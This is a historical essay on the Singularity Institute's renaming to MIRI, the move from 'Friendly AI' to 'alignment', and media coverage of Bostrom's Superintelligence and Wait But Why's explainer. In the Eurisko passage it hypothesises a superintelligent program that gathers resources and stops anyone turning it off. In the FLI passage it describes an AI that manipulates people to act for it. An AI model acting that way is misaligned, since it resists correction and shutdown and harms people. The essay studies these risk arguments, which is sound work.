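Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how he became sure, some time after 2002. He was writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thought. When he compared it with natural selection and human intelligence, he saw that all three narrow the range of possible futures. A machine that linked its actions to predicted outcomes could do the same for any outcome. He realised that his own 1997 design for an AI would have pointlessly wiped out humanity by turning everything it could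 reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He says he can't vouch for the order of these events or the year. MIRI dates the change to between 2000 and 2003.

MIRI's later history and Yudkowsky's essay both contradict the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which says the institute had argued since its founding that self-improving AI was an existential risk. Their accounts are easier to believe because they are less flattering. The institute's tax forms, quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, also show the emphasis moving from building AI to making sure it turns out well.

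| Years | Purpose stated on the tax forms |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying AGI, and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technologies |
| From 2013 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

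The word "Friendly" appears from the first year, but charities file these forms after the year ends, so the wording may reflect what the founders thought in 2001. None of the four statements contains the word "Singularity" or refers to accelerating change.

### The Summits and the university

Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute shared an audience early on. In early 2001, the Foresight Institute's readers could find both the Singularity Institute's plan to implement the Singularity and an announcement of Kurzweil's new website, where "Singularity" meant very rapid technological change. That May, Kurzweil's site published the Singularity Institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001).

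The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. In its press release about buying the conference, Singularity University (2012) first named the institute as the founder, then Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Shortly before the first summit, Thiel had matched $100,000 of donations to the institute. The event ran every year until 2012, in the San Francisco area or New York, and covered brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI.

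The Singularity Summit brought the institute a large audience and respected speakers. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* puts regular attendance at over 800 and lists Chalmers, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler among the speakers, along with the AI researcher Peter Norvig and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. It also mentions a front-page article in Time, presumably Grossman's. When people from the institute visited IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, in December 2012, the notice for their talk introduced them by mentioning the Summit, its thousand or so attendees and its coverage in The New York Times and Scientific American.

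However, the speakers talked about whatever interested them. Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a short history by a supporter of the institute, calls the Summit "always off-topic" for its organisers. People from the institute sometimes spoke about the intelligence explosion, but they also often spoke about other subjects, such as how to reason well. Someone could attend for two days and leave with little idea of what the institute was worried about.

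Singularity University, founded in 2008, made the meaning of "singularity" even less clear. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported Kurzweil's announcement of the school at the TED conference and his plan for a first session of about 40 students at a NASA campus in Silicon Valley. By 2012 it taught AI and robotics alongside energy, biotechnology, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. Fox thought that most of this had little to do with the singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense, because the school dealt with the next generation of technology and hardly at all with the 2040s. He had heard graduates use "Singularity" as the school's name, as in "I was at Singularity last week". A commenter replied that the school would surely disagree, because its whole purpose was to help people take part in accelerating change.

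The two organisations also shared Kurzweil, at least on paper. Fox wrote that Kurzweil served on the institute's board in varying capacities until 2010. According to a commenter who had looked at the minutes, there had been a misunderstanding, and Kurzweil didn't know he was on the board for most of that time. Outsiders who saw his name on the list couldn't have known that.

### Taken for Kurzweil's followers

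In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky for the video discussion site Bloggingheads.tv. In the introduction to a second interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), Horgan explained that the first had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. This is unusually good evidence of the confusion because Horgan was admitting his own mistake and had nothing to gain by it.

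Most of the other evidence comes from supporters. One wrote that academics often could not tell the institute from Singularity University, and assumed it was behind everything with "singularity" in the title. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, opened a LessWrong discussion, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012), with a more detailed story. A potential supporter had sent the institute's summary of its mission to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves. According to Muehlhauser, the summary contained nothing about accelerating change, and the institute's own researchers tended to have no view on Moore's law.

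Muehlhauser only guessed that the researcher had not read the summary. If he was right, the researcher had treated an argument against smooth growth curves as an argument against a claim about self-improving AI. But one commenter reread the summary and noted that, according to its first paragraph, AI beyond some threshold "would snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements". The commenter pointed out that this sounds a lot like accelerating change to someone who already knows Kurzweil's work.

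### Arguments over a new name

Muehlhauser worried about smart people who never contacted the institute because they thought it was arguing for Kurzweil's curves, and he asked how often this happened. A friend in Britain avoided the word "singularity" when talking about AI risk because the people he knew found that kind of singularity "a bit mental". Muehlhauser proposed four names to start with: the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. The Center for AI Safety was popular with commenters, but several thought Beneficial Architectures Research sounded like a project on better buildings.

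One commenter said that explaining the difference might not work, because a listener who already connects the singularity with technology curves may hear the explanation as a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with such curves and decide it isn't worth looking into.

Others wanted to keep the name because it attracted people who liked thinking about the far future, some of them very able, and distinguished the institute from dozens of academic AI centres. The Singularity Summit also provided much of the institute's revenue. One commenter had vaguely confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and thought better of him for it, assuming he had written character recognition software. Another objected that the institute was considering an expensive and risky step on the basis of anecdotes, and suggested adding a line about AI safety under the existing name. The objection was fair, because nobody in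 the discussion had counted how many people the word "Singularity" put off.

Even the most hostile commenters made reasonable objections. One considered a sudden intelligence explosion a type of singularity, which it is under Yudkowsky's own division into three schools. Another argued that "Center for AI Safety" would mislead people into thinking the institute worked on things like self-driving cars. A third, more polite commenter doubted that reading further would win over a sceptical academic, because many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, remained unconvinced after learning more about the institute, and a different name would not have changed his mind. He talked with the staff in early 2011, corresponded about their work that summer, and in May 2012 published his reasons for not recommending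 the institute to donors.

Hardware trends also mattered more to the institute than Muehlhauser suggested. In the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why the full name ended in "for Artificial Intelligence". He said that too few people cared about enhancing human intelligence to support such projects, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He treated Moore's law as a reason to hurry, though he did not use it to date the arrival of AI.

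### The sale and the reasons given

Muehlhauser had written that the institute would almost certainly not change its name within the next year. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org web address. In the press release, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of the word "singularity" "has broadened" since 2000 and that the institute would take a new name so that nobody would confuse the two organisations.

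He told supporters that the sale was part of a larger change. The institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit and LessWrong, and now it could say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers. According to Timelines, Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form.

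On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's official reason for the change was that the sale agreement required it, to avoid "brand confusion" with Singularity University. It chose the new name based on market research. Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's activities change over time. The new name was also easy to spell and suited the move towards technical research. MIRI added that its mission remained the same.

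MIRI's announcement refers to confusion between two organisations, whereas Muehlhauser had worried about confusion between two ideas. It does not mention Kurzweil's curves or the people they might have kept away. Muehlhauser ran the institute and had expressed his worry only months earlier, so it is reasonable to infer that this worry made the sale more attractive. But the sale also brought in money and let the institute drop a conference that no longer fitted its plans, and once the institute had sold the brand, it needed another name anyway.

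Fox suggested another motive. The software industry had treated "artificial intelligence" as a taboo phrase since funding and interest collapsed in the early 1990s, so the institute dropped two taboo terms at once by choosing "machine intelligence". MIRI did not give this reason itself. On his personal website, Yudkowsky was blunter about "Singularity" than the announcement had been. He wrote that the word had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget it.

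Horgan's 2016 interview with Yudkowsky shows that the new name did little by itself to clear up the confusion. Horgan knew by then that Yudkowsky did not follow Kurzweil, and asked how their visions differed. Yudkowsky said that AI is a software problem whose timing nobody can predict from Moore's law, that people merging with machines is an unlikely route to the first superhuman minds, and that good outcomes will take hard work. He also thought that the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is close to denying accelerating change. He had stopped using the word "Singularity", which he said had become a "suitcase word" with incompatible meanings.

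Horgan next asked whether Yudkowsky had a chance of becoming a superintelligent cyborg, and of becoming immortal. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would add the cyborg. He pointed out that two things can never be more probable together than either is alone, though extra detail often makes a story sound more convincing. At a 1982 forecasting congress, one group of experts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete break in diplomatic relations than another group gave to the break alone. The same error can make the combined story of the singularity seem more plausible than any of its parts.

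### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The institute's technical term, "Friendly AI", also caused trouble. When commenters in 2012 proposed names containing "Friendly", others objected that people would imagine research into androids that make friends with humans. In a later discussion, *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, someone who talked to parts of the British government about the risks of AGI called the term "something of an albatross", because using it in those meetings would have undermined the case.

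MIRI replaced the term "Friendly AI" in the autumn of 2014. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, recalls that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. He remembers the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the word, but Russell told another commenter that he had not coined it. *Resolved: who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* instead traces the term to an essay Russell published that November, which used the phrase "the value alignment problem". MIRI dropped "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem.

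The agenda's title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, so at MIRI the new word, "alignment", still referred to superintelligence. But the word doesn't imply that a system is superhuman or improves itself, so researchers working on more ordinary systems could use it too. It spread widely from 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum for researchers both put it in their names.

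## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its press coverage

In the first chapter of his best-selling book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom explained why he would not use the word "singularity", which MIRI had dropped from its name the year before. He separated the danger of intelligent machines from the story of accelerating technology. Newspapers and magazines soon joined the two again, sometimes with help from the scientists they quoted.

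### The word Bostrom gave up

Bostrom says on the first page that his book is not about technological acceleration, exponential growth or the other notions that people call "the singularity". A few pages later, he writes that people have used the word confusedly in many senses, and that it has picked up "techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings are irrelevant to his argument. He keeps only one related idea, the intelligence explosion, and in particular the machine superintelligence it might produce.

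His layout is less helpful, because the disclaimer introduces a section on economic growth through history, with two graphs of world output, one for the past 10,000 years and one for the years since 1700. On both, the line stays low for most of the period and then shoots up. Someone who skims these pages could easily think his case rests on the graphs, although he says it need not.

According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), *Superintelligence* grew out of a book he was writing about threats to human survival in general. That book had chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but the chapter on AI outgrew the others.

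### Which steps need an intelligence explosion

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) summarized Bostrom's argument in order. The left column below follows his summary.

| Step in Bostrom's argument | Does it need an intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|
| AI has a fair chance of reaching human level by mid-century | No |
| Machines can go far beyond people, since engineers can copy them, edit them and add memory and processing power | No |
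| The rise from human level to superintelligence may be fast | An explosion is the main reason to expect this, but not the only one |
| One project may get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide | Mostly, since rivals could keep up with slow progress |
| Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | No |
| Agents with very different goals have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources | No |
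| Unless designers choose the goals with great care, the likely result is catastrophe | Partly, since a slow rise would leave time to correct mistakes |

Bostrom defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. After a crossover point, the system can improve itself, so the effort grows with its intelligence.

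If effort is proportional to intelligence, the outcome depends on recalcitrance. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and can grow hyperbolically if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, it cancels out the added effort, and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion.

Brundage thought the book hardly settled which of these would happen. He cited Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve them all and get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds it up. If Hanson and Grace are right, one project is less likely to take over suddenly, but that doesn't make machines more likely to have good goals.

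Superintelligence could also arrive suddenly without any machine improving itself. In a scenario that Khatchadourian reports, researchers work for decades to bring machines to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot". Bostrom points out that the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical, so engineers may find it easy to get from one to the other. Progress could look slow and harmless until researchers were one step from superintelligence.

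The argument about goals doesn't depend on how fast an AI becomes powerful. Bostrom compares a superintelligence to a genie that grants exactly what people ask for, even if they would dislike the result. His colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy and buries everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The instruction would be just as bad if the AI had taken a century to become powerful, though people would have had more chances to notice. Brundage thought the book would be useful for designing weaker AI systems even if superintelligence never arrived.

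He also complained that the media often misrepresented it. Bostrom had argued that controlling a superintelligence is hard enough to justify starting work decades early. Opinion writers tried to debunk the warnings by listing things AI could not yet do, but the limits of AI in 2015 did not refute this argument.

### Hawking in The Independent and on the BBC

Shortly before Bostrom's book came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an article for The Independent about the film *Transcendence*. They discussed autonomous weapons as a near-term problem, economic upheaval as a medium-term one and loss of control as a long-term one. In the long-term part, they combined Good's feedback loop with Vinge's term and the film's in a single sentence, writing that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design, triggering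 what Vinge called a "singularity" and Johnny Depp's character calls "transcendence".

They wrote that a superhuman AI could, for example, outsmart financial markets and develop weapons that nobody understands. They did not explain why it would use these abilities against people, and said only that its long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it.

The headline of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quoted Hawking alone as asking whether we take AI seriously enough, but the quotation does not appear in the article. The picture caption also named only Hawking, leaving out Russell, the only AI researcher among the four. The line under the headline was more faithful, since it credited a group of scientists and kept their condition, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Transcendence trailer*, guessed that Tegmark had started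 and written the article, because it closely resembled an earlier piece by Tegmark. Moss (2014), in a notice on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, described the article more soberly as a call for more research on possible risks.

That December, the BBC asked Hawking about new software that predicted which words he wanted to use. He replied that such primitive AI had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, was a fair summary of his answer.

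Hawking's explanation combined an intelligence explosion with competition between species, and he did not mention the machine's goals. A reader could reasonably conclude that high intelligence is dangerous in itself. For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. He said that nobody can know whether a machine more intelligent than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us, which is close to the event-horizon view. Readers heard that AI would outcompete people or that its behaviour was unknowable, but they did not hear Bostrom's reasons for expecting trouble from badly chosen goals.

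The BBC put Carpenter's remarks under the subheading "Rise of the robots", although neither man was talking about robots. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* went further and opened with a "robot revolution". As evidence that robots were getting smarter, it reported that a computer program had passed the Turing test in June, for which it had to convince 30% of human judges that it was a person. The program had no body, and fooling people in conversation is weak evidence that it could redesign itself.

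### Musk's demon and the Terminator

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked him about AI. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives much of his answer. Musk said that if he had to guess, our biggest existential threat was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He compared AI to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he summons.

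Time's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described his warning as "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had used the words "guess" and "probably". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* added in its headline that Musk thought so. Neither headline mentioned oversight, his one practical proposal.

Musk's demon story works as a warning against overconfidence about controlling AI. But a demon wants to do harm, whereas Bostrom's genie may ruin the person making the wish even though it has no ill will. Someone who remembers only the demon will look for malice and not think to check whether the instructions were right.

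Writers shared responsibility for this with editors. In July, Dowd (2014) had quoted Musk in the New York Times column *Silicon Valley Sharknado* as saying that the human characters in the *Terminator* films did not expect their machines to turn evil. Dowd also defined Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when computers overtake human brains and dated it to 2045, though Kurzweil had forecast far more than that for 2045. In the same sentence, Dowd gave 2029 as Kurzweil's date for AI that matches people.

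Pictures of the Terminator appeared even with articles about people who expected AI to turn out well. In 2014 Carole Cadwalladr wrote a feature for The Guardian about Kurzweil and the prospects for AGI. The writer Calum Chace thought it worth reading but noted its "obligatory Terminator photo", which he assumed a sub-editor had added. A machine that hunts people down is an especially poor illustration of Kurzweil's views, since he hopes that people will merge with machines.

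In *Life, but not as we know it*, a study of AI in popular culture, Goode (2018) found that sensational articles used Skynet, the AI that commands the machines in the Terminator films, to represent the danger of AI, while sober ones used it to mock people who worried. Readers of both learned to connect concern about AI with a machine that becomes conscious and rebels.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an organisation that campaigns on risks from technology, later tried to correct this. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which FLI published, takes a headline about Hawking and the "rise of robots" and identifies three mistakes in the usual article of this kind, about consciousness, evil and robots. A person hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the people it is fired at. A superintelligent AI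 would not need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could pay or manipulate people to act for it. FLI has an interest in making the concern look respectable, but its three points accurately describe Bostrom's argument, which mentions no hatred and requires no robots.

### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015 FLI held a closed three-day conference in Puerto Rico for about 70 researchers and then published the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) found only two mildly gloomy statements in the letter, one about "potential pitfalls". According to the magazine, CNET and BBC News still presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research, and neither quoted anyone who had worked on the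 letter.

One of the contributors, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, told Popular Science that AI systems often have fairly high-level goals, and that researchers should make sure the systems do not achieve those goals by drastically unexpected means. The magazine's example was a mortgage company's software that breaks privacy law by searching too deeply through an applicant's data. Such software would be misaligned despite having only ordinary ability. Selman complained that the popular press went straight to superintelligence and AI taking over, which he considered one possible worry but not a big one.

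The magazine then overcorrected. Its writer accused journalists of lying and argued that there is nothing to safeguard against until someone shows that runaway AI is possible in principle. Selman doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, arguing that more resources do not bring exponential gains. Even if that is true, the mortgage software needs safeguards just as much. The news stories had exaggerated, but the letter's companion document did include a section on superintelligence. Days later, Musk committed $10 million to FLI's research grants, and the writer added a note admitting to having perhaps underplayed the institute's interest in acting soon on superintelligence.

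Bostrom's worry was the opposite of Selman's. He told Khatchadourian he feared that researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He also saw an advantage in treating all these concerns as parts of one larger subject, since this could build bridges between communities. Combining several problems in one letter can attract more signatures, but it also lets journalists choose which problem to put in the headline.

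### The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom

Khatchadourian's profile appeared in November 2015 with a subtitle about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction", although he complains in the text that headlines had reduced the debate to doom or a reprieve from doom. The caption under the main illustration quotes Bostrom's remark that humanity's very long-term future may be relatively easy to predict. Bostrom was talking about technology in general. It may be unclear where a traveller will be after one hour, but after five hours she will have arrived. Similarly, he argues, people will eventually make every important invention that is possible if they keep trying. This argument doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will be dangerous.

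Khatchadourian's article explains misalignment better than the news reports did. He describes Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches. It fielded thousands of small, immobile ships, mostly as cannon fodder, and won a national tournament. A year later it won again by making its damaged ships sink themselves. Khatchadourian says that Eurisko was nowhere near superintelligent, but that a superintelligent program trying to win the same game might gather resources and prevent anyone from turning it off, with as little regard for people as people have for ants. He separates what Eurisko did from what such a program might do, so readers can tell the evidence from the argument.

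Khatchadourian, however, brings back the connection to the singularity that Bostrom had removed. He calls the book a response to ideas Bostrom encountered as a member of the transhumanist movement, whose members expected accelerating technology to bring drastic changes that could converge in "the Singularity". This is fair as biography, since Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and has arranged for a company to freeze his body when he dies. But his argument does not depend on why he became interested in superintelligence. Khatchadourian also writes that AI might be "a rupture in the fabric of history", which is almost exactly Kurzweil's definition of the singularity, which Time had repeated.

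### Eden's report for policy makers

Amnon Eden, who had co-edited a book of essays for and against the singularity, tried to clear up the confusion for policy makers in *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016). He concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three features: acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity, meaning a turning point in history past which nobody can foresee events. He distinguished two scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent, and without precautions they may threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with technology, become superintelligent themselves and overcome disease, ageing and hunger.

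Eden wrote that the popular media mix up the two and gave Cadwalladr's feature as an example. He also cited an article in the technology magazine Ars Technica that was meant to debunk myths about AI but made the same mistake. These two examples show that respectable publications mixed up the ideas, but they don't show how often this happened.

He also found that critics attacked film plots and even attributed those plots to writers who had rejected them. Nearly all serious authors, he wrote, expect the danger to come from indifference. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it, and motorway builders do not hate the ants in their path.

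Eden says that a superintelligence could be lethally indifferent whether it was artificial or posthuman, which undermines his division between a dangerous singularity and a hopeful one. Vinge had the same doubt about enhanced people in 1993, when he imagined them forming a sinister elite.

Another problem is that Eden's definition makes superintelligence part of the singularity. Kurzweil's 2005 definition does not mention superintelligence, so it would not fit. Eden's definition does at least list three claims that a critic can accept or reject separately. His example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special break in history. However, a policy maker who learns that dangerous AI is a kind of singularity, and that every singularity involves acceleration, might conclude that slowing technological progress would remove the danger. Bostrom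 had stopped using the word "singularity" to prevent that kind of inference.

### Bostrom's terms after publication

Goode discusses Bostrom as part of singularity discourse. He writes that on Kurzweil's forecast "superintelligence" will have arrived by 2045, and he cites Bostrom's book for the term. But he accurately reports that Bostrom fears an indifferent AI, not a malicious one. Goode also defends vivid storytelling, arguing that the public will not engage with such a technical subject without it. That is a good reason to use stories, but not to choose the Terminator over the machine that turns the world into paperclips, which is just as memorable and closer to what Bostrom meant.

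By 2024, at least one retrospective had largely merged the concepts Bostrom kept separate. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* introduces superintelligence as "also known as" the singularity, strong AI, AGI and artificial superintelligence. Bostrom had explicitly dropped the term "singularity", and he had treated human-level and superhuman AI as separate stages, though he thought progress might not slow down at the first. Treating the two stages as the same thing removes the question of how AI would get from one to the other, including the dispute over recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make a system more intelligent.

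The reviewer for Quillette also explains that a superintelligence's goals may be "orthogonal to" human goals, meaning at variance with them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence does not determine goals, so a superintelligence could have good ones. If "orthogonal" means "opposed", the conflict is assumed from the start and instrumental convergence is not needed to explain it. The reviewer's fourteen-step outline of the book omits instrumental convergence. Much of the review questions whether a machine could ever be conscious or learn to hate people, though the reviewer later concedes, "in fairness to Bostrom", that his machine would not need to hate anyone.

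## Wait But Why's 2015 explainer, read step by step

Bostrom had made his case without relying on the story of accelerating technology. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban brought that story back as the start of the argument, in two posts on Wait But Why that total 23,532 words, according to Product Hunt's *ai revolution*. Urban combined most of Bostrom's dangers with most of Kurzweil's hopes. In his account, technology speeds up, machines reach human-level intelligence, one of them becomes superintelligent within hours, and humanity then either dies out or becomes immortal.

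In May 2015, Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI when it changed its name, published *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He wrote that he generally agreed with the posts, then corrected them quotation by quotation. He was recruiting for MIRI and wanted readers to take the danger seriously, so he had little reason to weaken Urban's argument more than accuracy required.

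### From a time traveller to human-level AI

Urban begins *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), his first post, with a thought experiment in which a man from 1750 visits 2015 and might die of shock. To shock someone else that badly, the man would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, before farming, because someone from 1500 would not be shocked enough. A hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language. Urban calls each gap a "Die Progress Unit". He uses Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns to explain why the gaps shrink from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to a couple of hundred.

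The unit measures how three imaginary people would react, so it is no more rigorous than Kurzweil's "year of progress". Hanson's estimates of economic doubling times are better evidence for the same long-run pattern. Urban also claims that the world changed more between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985, and Muehlhauser warned that people dispute this heavily. It might be true of information technology but false of energy and transport. Muehlhauser listed Thiel, a co-founder of the Singularity Summit, among those who think innovation has slowed. But he added that most of what Urban says doesn't depend much on who is right.

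Urban then gives more computing power and a way to make the computer smart as the two keys to human-level AI. The growth of computing power is good evidence for the first. But Muehlhauser pointed out that a machine need not match the brain's raw capacity, since its design might be more efficient, just as a plane isn't built much like a bird.

The evidence for the second key is much thinner. Urban mentioned optimistic estimates that scientists could reverse-engineer the brain by 2030, and wrote that they had already emulated a tiny flatworm's brain. Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't," and suspected that approximately zero neuroscientists expected the 2030 date to be met. Urban also thought that most routes to human-level AI involve a machine improving itself. Muehlhauser asked who had said so, and expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before that level, with self-improvement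 mattering mainly afterwards.

### Ninety minutes to superintelligence

The next step is an intelligence explosion. A machine as clever as a "village idiot" improves its own intelligence until it reaches Einstein's level, which makes further improvements easier, and the process repeats. Kottke's *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015) quotes the passage in which Urban calls this "the ultimate example of The Law of Accelerating Returns".

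That sentence merges two claims. Kurzweil's law, as Urban explains it, is about whole societies building on earlier knowledge over centuries, while an intelligence explosion is about one program improving itself over hours. If the explosion were an example of the law, all history since 12,000 BC would count as evidence for it, but that history doesn't show how far a program could improve itself.

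Urban illustrates the leap with a machine that takes decades to understand the world as well as a four-year-old. Within an hour of reaching that level, it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and 90 minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban says only that this could happen and does not explain what 170,000 times more intelligent would mean. Muehlhauser objected that a lot of learning comes from interacting with the world, which can mean waiting for slow natural processes; even a one-second experiment would be slow for such a machine.

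In his second post, Urban makes a better argument about how far above people a machine could get. He distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better. A chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't assemble an intricate model with custom tools, because it lacks abilities that people have. He then draws intelligence as a staircase, with a chimp just below a human and a superintelligence many steps above. The comparison makes it plausible that intelligence far above ours is possible, but it isn't evidence that a machine would reach it quickly. Urban also notes that his placement of the animals on the stairs is a rough guess.

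### How Urban reached 2060

Urban turned to a survey for dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that they invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They chose the term because "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups, and they also avoided the phrase "human-level". Urban's footnote brings back two of the terms they avoided, by expanding their abbreviation as "Human-Level Machine Intelligence" and equating it with AGI.

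The median respondent gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by 2040. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. They didn't ask when the chance would reach 50%, so Urban guesses twenty years and says that the guess is his own. It is reasonable, since a straight line between the two answers reaches 50% after about nineteen years. He then adds the twenty years to 2040 and gets 2060.

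But medians don't always add up like this. Suppose three experts expect human-level AI in 2030, 2040 and 2060, and superintelligence 40, 10 and 20 years later. Adding the median gap of 20 years to the median date of 2040 gives 2060, but the experts' own dates for superintelligence are 2070, 2050 and 2080, with a median of 2070. By the end of the post, Urban has dropped his caution and writes that "the median expert put that moment at 2060".

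The choice of experts makes a larger difference. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) also points out this weakness. Muehlhauser recommended using the figures for the most-cited group. In the table, the 2080 date and the sums in the last row follow from the survey's figures.

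| | All 170 respondents | The 29 most-cited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2040 | 2050 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 years after that | 10% | 5% |
| Chance within 30 years after that | 75% | 50% |
| Date of superintelligence by Urban's method | 2060 | 2080 |
| Extremely good outcome | 24% | 20% |
| Extremely bad outcome (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 8% |
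| Anything in between | 58% | 72% |

Urban found support in a poll by James Barrat, in which 42% expected AGI by 2030 and another 25% by 2050. But Barrat had also polled people at an AGI conference, so the agreement is unsurprising. Sceptics may also have stayed away from Müller and Bostrom's larger survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences they surveyed, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 other people who had not answered and got three more responses. These did not suggest later dates, but they were far too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away.

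A bigger problem is that Urban's 2060 date assumes a slow rise to superintelligence, while the danger he describes comes from a fast one, the 90-minute leap. He explains that Bostrom calls the rise, or takeoff, fast if it takes minutes, hours or days and slow if it takes decades or centuries, so Urban's twenty-year gap is a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, superintelligence would come almost immediately after human-level AI, around 2040 on the same figures. The twenty-year gap would also give people time to study human-level machines and correct their faults.

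Muehlhauser noted that a fast leap was a minority view, and the survey supports this. The median respondent gave a leap within two years only a 10% chance, and a leap within hours can't be more likely than that. A 10% chance of something so dangerous would still justify preparing for it, and Urban could have argued that without presenting a fast leap as the expected outcome.

### Extinction or immortality

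Urban pictures every species walking along a balance beam. Most have fallen off one side into extinction, and Bostrom believes a species could also fall off the other side, into immortality. Urban concludes that superintelligence would probably push humanity off one side or the other. The fossil record is good evidence for the extinction side, since 99.9% of species have died out, but no species has ever become immortal.

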